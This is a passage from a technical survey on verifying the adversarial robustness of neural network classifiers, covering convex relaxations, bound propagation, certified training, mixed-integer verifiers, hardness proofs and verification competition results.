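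*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a small network of sigmoid units, which have a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a kink. The true range of one output is 0.127 to 0.392, but the relaxation gives 0.039 to 0.495, an interval 72% wider.

### From a positive margin to a lower bound on ρ

Once every ReLU is either linear or relaxed to a triangle, a linear program for each other label finds the smallest margin over that label. Every real input within ε, together with the values it produces in the network, satisfies the constraints. So if the smallest margin is positive for every other label, this certifies that no input within ε can change the label. If the margin is zero or negative for any of them, the solution may be a real adversarial example or a combination of values that no input produces.

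For the small network at ε = 2.4 the program is

minimise 13 − h1 − 4·h2 + h3
subject to −2.4 ≤ x ≤ 2.4, h1 = x + 10,
h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ −x − 1, h2 ≤ 1.4(2.4 − x)/4.8,
h3 ≥ 0, h3 ≥ −x − 2, h3 ≤ 0.4(2.4 − x)/4.8.

The solution is x = −2 with h2 ≈ 1.28 and h3 = 0, where the relaxed margin is about −0.13. In the real network, h2 is 1 at x = −2 and the margin is 1. The lowest real margin in the range is 0.2, at x = −2.4. So the network is robust at ε = 2.4, but the program can't prove it.

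A smaller ε shrinks both the range of inputs and the triangles, and the largest ε that still gives a certificate is a lower bound on ρ. Binary search finds it by repeatedly halving the gap between an ε that gives a certificate and one that doesn't. At ε = 2 the smallest relaxed margin is 1, which is a certificate. At 2.5 it is −0.4, at 2.25 it is 0.28 and at 2.375 it is −0.07. The search converges to a lower bound of about 2.35. The single-region estimate from 2016 gave an upper bound of 3, so the two linear programs place ρ, whose true value is 2.5, between about 2.35 and 3.

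### Bounds without a solver

Solving a linear program for every unit and every label is slow. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) avoids this by working with the dual problem.

The baker's problem from the first section shows how a dual works. The cost is 2a + 3b, and the constraints include a + b ≥ 4 and a ≤ 3. Multiplying the first constraint by 3 gives 3a + 3b ≥ 12, and subtracting the second gives 2a + 3b ≥ 9. This proves that no purchase costs less than 9, without comparing any purchases. Any valid choice of multiples proves a lower bound, so there is no need to find the best one, though a worse choice gives a weaker bound. For example, doubling the first constraint shows only that the cost is at least 8.

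Wong and Kolter showed that for a relaxed ReLU network, a single backward pass through the layers produces valid multiples. The pass is almost the same calculation that gives a network's gradient. On the small network it starts from the weights in the margin, which are −1, −4 and 1. A unit with a negative weight lowers the margin most when its output is large, so the pass replaces h2 with the upper edge of its triangle. A unit with a positive weight lowers the margin most when its output is small, so the pass replaces h3 with a line that lies below the ReLU, h = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. At ε = 2.4 this gives

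m ≥ 0.2 + x/6 − α(x + 2).

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The best choice, α = 1/6, gives −0.13, exactly the linear program's answer. Wong and Kolter fixed α at u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper edge, instead of searching for the best value. Here the slope is 1/12, and the bound is −0.17. The same kind of pass also gives l and u for each hidden unit if we treat that unit as the output.

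Other researchers arrived at similar algorithms, known as bound propagation, by replacing ReLUs with lines directly, without solving a linear program or its dual. Weng and colleagues reported that their version, Fast-Lin, was at least a hundred times faster than methods based on linear programming, with bounds of similar quality. CROWN and DeepPoly choose α separately for each unit to keep the line close to the ReLU. The α,β-CROWN verifier builds on CROWN.

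*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that all of these methods approximately solve the same linear program. Fast-Lin is the backward pass with Wong and Kolter's fixed α, and CROWN is the same pass with α chosen separately for each unit.

| Method on the small network | Largest ε certified |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1.40 |
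| Bound propagation with α = 0 | 2.33 |
| Bound propagation with α = u/(u − l) | 2.34 |
| Triangle relaxation, solved exactly | 2.35 |
| True ρ | 2.50 |

For h3, the line with α = 0 has the smallest area between it and the ReLU, but it gives a slightly worse bound than the steeper line. So fitting each unit closely doesn't guarantee the best bound on the margin. Wu and colleagues make the same point about sigmoid networks.

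### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast methods only approximate the linear program, so it was natural to hope that solving it exactly would give much better bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that no method that relaxes each ReLU separately in this way can give a better bound than the exact solution, and called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Working with the dual doesn't avoid the limit, because even the dual of the original problem, with the real ReLUs in place of the triangles, has the same optimal value as the linear program.

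They then measured the gap between the barrier and the true value. To get the tightest limits, they had to solve linear programs for every unit in the network. At about 10 seconds per unit for each image, testing ten images on a network of 10,000 units would take one processor around 11 days, so they used a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

The table shows some of their MNIST results, as mean distances over ten images with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. The fast bound is Wong and Kolter's, and PGD gives an upper bound on ρ.

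| Network | Training | Fast lower bound | Best LP lower bound | PGD upper bound | PGD ÷ LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 2.8 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 | 1.8 |
| Small convolutional | For the relaxation | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 | 1.4 |
| Nine layers of 500 units | Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 2.7 |
| Nine layers of 500 units | Adversarial | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 | 4.5 |

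For all MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the upper bounds from PGD were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the linear program's lower bounds. On CIFAR-10, they were 1.5 to 2 times as large. Solving the program exactly instead of using the fast approximation raised the lower bound by 26% on the first network in the table and by 5% on the third, which is too little to close the gap.

The relaxation may not account for the whole gap, because PGD can overstate ρ. Ten images are also a small sample. The comparison between the fast and exact bounds is coarse, since Salman's group stopped searching for the exact bound once they had it to within 5% of the fast bound's size. On three of the networks trained for the relaxation, the exact program's mean is exactly 5% above the fast one. The real improvement on those networks could be up to about twice as large, but most of the gap would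 remain.

### Tighter relaxations

Some of the looseness comes from giving each neuron its own triangle, as the small network shows. At the linear program's solution for ε = 2.4, h2 is on the upper edge of its triangle. That point is a mixture of two real states of the network, 92% of the state at x = −2.4 and 8% of the state at x = 2.4. The same mixture would make h3 about 0.37, which would raise the margin to 0.23. But because h3 has a separate triangle, the program can still set h3 to 0.

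A relaxation that covered h2 and h3 together would exclude this combination. Its minimum margin at ε = 2.4 would be 0.2, the true value, and it would certify the small network for every ε below 2.5. Multi-neuron methods such as kPoly relax several units jointly, but they need more computation. Semidefinite programming also accounts for interactions between the units of a layer. Salman and colleagues note that it is tighter than the triangles on some networks and looser on others.

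Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found a way past the barrier that still handles one unit at a time. The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of its weighted sum z and ignores the separate inputs that make up z. Take a unit with two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and output

h = max(0, a + b − 1).

Here z runs from −1 to 1, so the triangle allows h to be as large as (a + b)/2. At a = 1 and b = 0 that is 0.5, although the true output is 0. The true output can never exceed a, because b is at most 1, or b, because a is at most 1. Adding the constraints h ≤ a and h ≤ b therefore forces h to be 0 at that point. The triangle's largest error can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

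However, the tightest relaxation of this kind may need many inequalities, up to 1,260 for a unit with ten inputs and about 5 × 10^30 for one with 100. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that, for any given point, an algorithm can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs. A solver can therefore wait to add an inequality until a solution violates it, much as the 2016 method did.

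They built two verifiers on this result, one that solves linear programs and one that only propagates bounds. The propagation method certified more images than the exact solution of the triangle relaxation, which ordinary bound propagation cannot do. In several tests, their verifiers also certified more images than kPoly.

### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Wong and Kolter mainly wanted to train networks that are easy to certify. Because their bound comes from a pass through the network, ordinary training software can calculate how the bound depends on the weights. They used certified training, which means they trained the network to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case loss within ε instead of its loss on the original images.

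Certified training made the bound much tighter. An ordinary MNIST network misclassified 1.07% of the original test images, and PGD at ε = 0.1 raised the error to 81.68%. The proven upper limit on its adversarial error was 100%, so the method couldn't certify any image. After certified training, the network misclassified 1.80% of the original test images, PGD raised the error to 4.11%, and the proven limit was 5.82%. The true adversarial error of that network is therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%.

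Robust training raised the error on unchanged images more when the images were harder to classify. On Fashion-MNIST, that error rose from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the proven limit on error under attack was 34.53% at ε = 0.1. Training the MNIST network took about five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies, is now the main score in this field. It has its own bias. As before, R is the true robust accuracy. Let U_V be the share of images that count toward R but that the verifier V fails to certify. Certified accuracy is then

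C_V = R − U_V.

So a certified score can only understate robustness, unlike an attack-based score, which can only overstate it. Certified training can raise the score by raising R, which makes the network more robust, or by lowering U_V, which only makes the network easier to verify. Wu and colleagues therefore describe a certified distance as a measure of both the network and the verifier.

Salman and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained two MNIST networks, each with two layers of 100 units, and bounded their adversarial error at ε = 0.1. The middle column comes from a slower exact method with a one-hour limit.

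| Training | Error found by PGD | Exact method | Upper limit from the best LP | Upper limit from the fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 15.86% | between 16.25% and 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For the relaxation | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The adversarially trained network looks 44 percentage points worse than the network trained for the relaxation when both are measured with the best linear program. The true difference is between 1.8 and 19.9 points, so the network trained for the relaxation is more robust, but at least half of its apparent lead comes from being easier to certify.

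The same is true of distances. In Salman's experiments, a wide convolutional network with adversarial training and a narrower one trained for the relaxation had almost equal upper bounds from PGD, averaging 0.181 and 0.184. Their certified distances were 0.078 and 0.123, so ranking by certificates would put the second network far ahead. The true distances lie between these bounds and may or may not support that ranking.

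Certified scores therefore favour networks trained to be certified, especially when training and measurement use the same relaxation. This resembles the circular test that Bastani's group criticised, except that a certified score can't overstate a network's robustness. A network overfitted to an attack may be much less robust than its score suggests. Comparing certified scores is instead unfair to the other networks, whose robustness the verifier can't confirm.

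### Certified training in 2026

Tighter relaxations have generally made the results of certified training worse, although one would expect them to help. The best methods rely on interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reviews the explanations. Jovanović and colleagues attributed the worse results to the training loss, which tighter relaxations make less continuous and harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues showed that training with intervals produces networks on which the interval bounds are tight.

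Interval training alone restricts a network too much and lowers its accuracy. Recent methods therefore combine the interval loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, with the loss on PGD examples, which is a lower bound. The combined loss is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

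AD-CERT, a method from Melis and colleagues, starts with an adversarially trained network, the teacher. It then trains a second network of the same shape, the student, to give the same probabilities on PGD examples as the teacher gives on the original images. The student's training loss also includes the interval loss. Melis and colleagues certified the students with α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with a search that splits the problem into cases, so it isn't subject to the convex relaxation barrier. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories.

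| Images | ε | Student, unchanged images | Student, certified | Student under AutoAttack | Teacher under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 98.97% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 41.99% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% |

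On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the proven upper limit on adversarial error has fallen from Wong and Kolter's 5.82% to 1.47%. Certificates prove that these students have a robust accuracy of at least 98.53%, and attacks show that it is at most 98.55%, a gap of two images in 10,000.

CIFAR-10 remains much harder. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy for a ReLU network is about 36%, and the student network misclassifies nearly half of the unchanged images. SortNet, an architecture built so that its outputs can't change faster than its inputs, reaches 40.39%. Plain interval training reaches 35.28%, so more elaborate methods have improved ReLU networks by about half a point at this perturbation size over several years. The improvement is roughly 9 points at 2/255 and 8 points on TinyImageNet.

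The ranking of the leading methods is less certain than their general level of certified accuracy. AD-CERT beats the best earlier ReLU method by 0.01 to 0.48 points. When Melis and colleagues reran it on CIFAR-10 for a second comparison, its certified accuracy changed by 0.12 and 0.24 points. CC-DIST, a rival method, has a published score of 64.60% at 2/255 but reached only 59.80% when they retrained it in their setup. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the difference.

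The teachers are an extreme case of the bias in certified scores. Melis and colleagues list the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero, because α,β-CROWN failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. If those ten images were a random sample, the verifier might still be able to certify as many as about 26% of all images. Even 26% would be far below the MNIST teacher's 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.1, and nobody knows where between these figures its true robust accuracy lies.

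The table shows which network is more robust in only one row, MNIST at ε = 0.3. There, the student's certified accuracy is 93.98%, and the teacher's accuracy under attack is 93.83%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the student is more robust on these test images, by at least 15 images in 10,000. In the other four rows, the teacher does better than the student under AutoAttack, but its true robust accuracy could be higher or lower than the student's.

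Melis and colleagues also varied the weight of the interval loss on TinyImageNet. As they reduced it, accuracy rose both on unchanged images and under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply as the networks became too hard for the verifier.

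## Can the exact distance be computed, and what did exact answers reveal?

The triangle relaxation is inexact because it drops the "or" in each ReLU. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, can keep every "or". Between 2017 and 2019, several groups used MILPs and related methods to build complete verifiers, programs that, given enough time, return either a certificate or an adversarial example for every input. On small networks these verifiers gave exact answers, so researchers could check how far off attacks and certificates had been.

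### A 0–1 variable for each ReLU

Take a ReLU that might switch, with output h and a weighted sum z between l and u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encoded it with one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0 (the "off" case), h ≤ u·a forces h to be 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1 (the "on" case), the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h = z, and h ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. In each case the remaining inequalities hold because z lies between l and u.

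Letting a take any value from 0 to 1 turns the MILP back into an ordinary linear program. The two inequalities that contain a then say that a is at least h/u and at most 1 + (h − z)/l. Such an a exists exactly when

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the upper edge of Ehlers's triangle. The triangle relaxation is therefore this MILP without the whole-number requirement. In the relaxed solution for the small network at ε = 2.4, h2 has a ≈ 0.92, so the unit is neither on nor off.

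### Branch and bound

If k ReLUs might switch, there are 2^k ways to set their 0–1 variables. Solvers avoid trying them all by using branch and bound. To check an input at a given ε, the method goes as follows:

1. Let every a range from 0 to 1, and solve the linear program for the smallest margin.
2. If the smallest margin is positive, discard this part of the problem, because it contains no adversarial example.
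3. Otherwise, run the real network on the x in the solution. If the label has changed, x is an adversarial example and the search ends.
4. If the label hasn't changed, pick a ReLU whose a is a fraction, split the problem into one part with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and return to step 1 for each part.

If the solver discards every part, it has certified the input. The small network at ε = 2.4 needs only one split.

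| Part of the problem | Inputs it covers | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Before splitting | −2.4 to 2.4 | −0.13 |
| h2 off | −1 to 2.4 | 0.6 |
| h2 on | −2.4 to −1 | 0.2 |

The relaxation's solution isn't a real adversarial example, so the solver splits h2 into two cases, on and off. Both cases have positive margins, which certifies the input, whereas the relaxation alone could certify it only up to ε ≈ 2.35. The solver doesn't need to split h3, because the triangle relaxation of h3 is accurate enough once h2 is fixed. At ε = 2.6, the smallest margin with h2 on is −0.2, at x = −2.6, which is a real adversarial example.

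To find ρ itself, the solver minimises the distance t, subject to the constraint that the label changes. It discards any part whose relaxed distance is at least as long as the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. The shortest distance is 3 with h2 off and 2.5 with h2 on, so ρ = 2.5.

A part in which every ReLU has a fixed state covers a single linear region. The 2016 estimate by Bastani and colleagues amounts to solving only the one of these parts that contains the original input.

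### Why no method is fast on every network

In the worst case, branch and bound must examine all 2^k combinations, and evidence from complexity theory makes it very probable that other exact methods have the same weakness. A problem is in NP if a short calculation can check any "yes" answer, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

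Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input for which the input and output satisfy given linear constraints. Anyone can check a "yes" by running the network on that input. To show that the problem is hard, they translated 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into networks. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause with items q1, q2 and q3:

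y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

For each clause, the result is 0 if all three items are false and 1 otherwise. With n clauses, the results can sum to n only if some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. So a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the proof has to exclude such values. The printed version requires max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to be between 0 and a small number δ, but this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is still allowed. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 would work, because this expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

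Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given L-infinity distance is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is therefore coNP-complete. A fragile input always has a short proof of its fragility, the adversarial example, but researchers don't expect every robust input to have a short proof of its robustness.

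The ReLUs make verification hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a network without them computes a linear function plus a constant, so each verification question becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

Approximating the distance can also be hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of units (for 10,000 units, ln n is about 9). The theorem covers the L1 norm, which sums the sizes of all the pixel changes, so it doesn't directly apply to the L-infinity distances in most of this work. Its proof also uses specially constructed networks. On small MNIST networks, the same group's fast bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact L-infinity distances.

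Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that approximating the largest output of a ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard. They also studied networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units has at most on the order of n^(h·d) linear regions. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, as conjectured, no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case than checking these regions one by one.

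*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which a little random noise would destroy. Soltanalian added noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight of networks whose weights lay between −1 and 1. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network disturbed in this way. Soltanalian states that this result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

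All these theorems rule out a method guaranteed to be fast on every network, but they give no running time for any particular one. Training doesn't normally produce a network that encodes a logic puzzle, so only experiments could show how hard the problem is on trained networks.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers to work on networks with hundreds of ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs that repeatedly corrects whichever constraint the current solution violates. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input z and output h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from max(0, z). When it finds such a difference, it corrects either z or h and continues. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after correcting that ReLU five times.

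Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft. Checking every combination of ReLU states could mean checking 2^300 cases, but Reluplex often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs. Each split narrowed the limits on other units, until all the remaining ReLUs were stable, meaning that they could no longer switch.

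The group also tested robustness at five inputs. For one, Reluplex found an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 and proved that none existed at ε = 0.025, so ρ lies between the two. Larger values of ε usually took longer to check because more ReLUs can switch on or off. Certifying one input took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 and about four hours at ε = 0.1.

### Exact adversarial error

General-purpose solvers did poorly at first. Katz's group gave eight simple problems about the ACAS Xu networks to Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. It solved three within a second and none of the others within four hours. Tjeng and colleagues also used Gurobi but computed minimum distances on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, mostly because they prepared the problem better.

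The preparation was mostly finding tight limits l and u. For each unit, their program, MIPVerify, began with interval arithmetic and solved linear programs only if the unit might still switch, since a stable unit needs no 0–1 variable. They also kept l and u separate, whereas most earlier MILP encodings had replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For h2 in the small network at ε = 2.4, where l is −3.4, that replacement would raise the upper limit from 1.4 to 3.4 and make the triangle 2.4 times as large. On one MNIST network, the replacement raised the average time per image from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

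Wong and Kolter had shown that that network's adversarial error at ε = 0.1 lay between 4.11% and 5.82%. Tjeng's group found an adversarial example or a certificate for every test image, which gave an exact error of 4.38%. This was the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier. The table also includes three networks with the same architecture that the group trained for larger budgets, using Wong and Kolter's certified training.

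| ε | Error on unchanged images | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Upper limit from the earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

Knowing the exact error lets us calculate both biases. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 fragile images out of 10,000, and the earlier certificate failed to certify 144 robust ones. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 and the certificate failed on 1,351. PGD looks worse if we exclude images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Among the remaining images that had an adversarial example within ε, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4.

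Exact answers also settled a comparison on which attacks and certificates disagreed. Tjeng and colleagues measured a larger convolutional network with certified training at ε = 0.3. PGD found an adversarial error of 19.70% for this network and 22.70% for the smaller one in the table, which suggested that the larger network was more robust. The earlier certificates suggested the opposite, with upper limits of 41.98% for the larger network and 35.03% for the smaller. The true error was between 24.12% and 24.19% for the larger network and 25.79% for the smaller, so the larger one was more robust, but by only a little over half the margin PGD had found.

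PGD nearly always found an adversarial example when the nearest one was well within ε, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance to the nearest one, ρ, approached ε. This is probably because fewer random starts lead to an adversarial example when only the edge of the permitted range is adversarial. On the small network, PGD's success rate with one random start rises from 31% at ε = 2.6 to practically 100% once ε exceeds 3, because the right-hand slope then leads to an adversarial example too.

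Tjeng's group pointed out that someone could exploit this pattern by training a network so that many of its nearest adversarial examples lie just inside ε. The network would look robust under PGD but still be fragile.

### Why one network took 39 times as long as another

Tjeng's group trained a second MNIST network on PGD examples, using the same architecture with 4,804 ReLUs. MIPVerify took 136 seconds per image on this network and 3.5 seconds on the one with certified training. The times differ mainly because the networks differ in how many ReLUs might switch within ε.

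| MNIST network, ε = 0.1 | Total ReLUs | ReLUs that might switch | Other labels ruled out before the search | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 |

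The large convolutional network has ten times as many ReLUs as the adversarially trained small one, but the solver needed a third of the time for it. Certified training minimises a bound that depends on the triangles, so it encourages weights for which few ReLUs need a triangle. This also tightens the limits on the scores, so the solver can rule out most other labels before it starts to branch.

Even 121 uncertain ReLUs have about 10^36 combinations, but the worst case hardly ever occurred. On the small network with certified training, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without branching, and computing limits took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds. The adversarially trained network also needed no branching on at least half of its images. A minority of hard images caused its high average, and the hardest required more than 50,000 linear programs.

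### When the solver runs out of time

Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image. If it had found neither an adversarial example nor a certificate by then, the image could be robust or fragile. This happened for 16.45% of images on a network with one layer of 500 units, which Raghunathan and colleagues had trained using a semidefinite relaxation. About 298 of its ReLUs might switch between active and inactive, and the solver could rule out none of the other labels in advance. Because of the unresolved images, the adversarial error at ε = 0.1 is known only to be between 14.36% and 30.81%, a range too wide for most comparisons.

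Raghunathan's own verifier, which uses a different method, certified 372 of the images on which Tjeng's had timed out. This would lower the upper limit to 27.09%.

Changing the network can also narrow the range. When Tjeng's group set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, and the range shrank to 15.03–18.26%. This doesn't show that removing weights made the network more robust, because the original network's true error could be lower than 15.03%.

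With a time limit, the result also depends on the solver. For the network whose exact error is 4.38%, the free solver GLPK gave only a range of 3.50% to 7.30%. The ranges from different solvers should still overlap, since each contains the true value unless numerical errors interfere.

### How close attacks came to the minimum

Exact distances are more informative than an exact error at one ε because they show how far an attack overshoots on each image. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial example for a given target label. They started from an example found by Carlini and Wagner's attack and ran a binary search, using Reluplex to check at each step whether a closer one existed, until they knew the distance to within 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

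The networks had to be tiny. Each had three layers of 24 units and an accuracy of about 97% on MNIST. The group paired each of ten images with all nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases per network. On the ordinary network, Reluplex finished only 38 cases with the L-infinity norm. In those, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038. The average improvement over the attack was about 12%, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance.

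In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest adversarial example, as it does on the small network at x = 0. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly toward the true nearest example, the attack found that example, but random moves didn't help much.

Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2023. They used nine small networks for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, with about 2,250 images from each dataset, and calculated exact L-infinity distances with MIPVerify. They then measured the distance from each image to the closest adversarial example found by any of six attacks or by random noise. This distance exceeded the true minimum by an average of 4.09% for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. The process took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

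The results exclude the cases in which the solver didn't reach an exact answer (12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), and the attacks may have done worse on those. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak classifiers, with accuracies between 32% and 56%.

Within each network, the attack distance predicted the true distance with an average R² above 0.99. Marro and Lombardi therefore suggested correcting attack distances with a fitted line. This could work for networks like theirs, but fitting the line requires exact distances for some images, and those are unavailable for large networks. None of the 18 networks used a defence that masks gradients, and such a defence could make the relationship much weaker.

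An average error of 4% in distance is compatible with PGD missing 43% of the fragile images at ε = 0.4, partly because PGD alone is weaker than a pool of attacks and partly because the two figures measure different things. If ρ is 0.39 and an attack overstates it by 4%, the attack's nearest adversarial example is at 0.406, and a test at ε = 0.4 counts the image as robust. If many images are this close to the threshold, an attack with a small average error in distance can still miss a large share of the fragile ones.

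On small networks, certificates were much less accurate than attacks. For two MNIST networks with ordinary training and layers of 20 units, Tjeng's group found that the best certified lower bound was less than half the true L-infinity distance. Salman and colleagues found a similar gap between PGD's upper bounds and their best lower bounds, but without exact distances they couldn't tell which bound was responsible. The results on small networks suggest that the relaxation causes most of the gap, at least for networks with ordinary training.

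### Whether adversarial training held up

Exact distances also allow a test of adversarial training that isn't circular. Carlini and colleagues retrained their tiny network on PGD examples, as Madry and colleagues had proposed, and compared the two versions on the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both. The average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Carlini and Wagner's attack overshot the minimum distance by about the same proportion before and after retraining, so retraining hadn't merely made adversarial examples harder for gradient searches to find.

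This is the evidence that Bastani's retraining experiment lacked, although it concerns a different training method and only ten images. The factor of 4.2 may also be too high for all 90 cases, because on the original network Reluplex tended to finish when the nearest adversarial example was close. If we take the best distance found in each case, whether or not Reluplex finished, the average rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. But most of the distances for the original network are then only upper bounds, so the true factor is unknown.

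In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the nearest adversarial example moved closer after retraining, by 12.8% on average. Reluplex also finished 81 of 90 cases on the retrained network, compared with 38 on the original. The researchers suspected this was because fewer of the retrained network's ReLUs were switching, but when they counted the ReLUs that changed state between each image and its adversarial example, they found no significant difference between the networks.

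## How large a network can be measured today, and can the answer be trusted?

Verifiers have become much faster since Reluplex, which took from seconds to days on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance problems. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 of these problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They did so at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs every tool on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost.

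### The 2026 competition

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The property is often that one image is robust at one ε. A tool scores by proving the property or returning a counterexample, which for robustness is an adversarial example.

The main track of the 2025 neural network verification competition had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks, or sets of related instances (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

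α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI system that writes software. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 2,679 and 2,637.

The 94% is somewhat inflated because 1,080 of the instances involve tiny networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080. It solved 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on six of the benchmarks.

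| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds | 80% |
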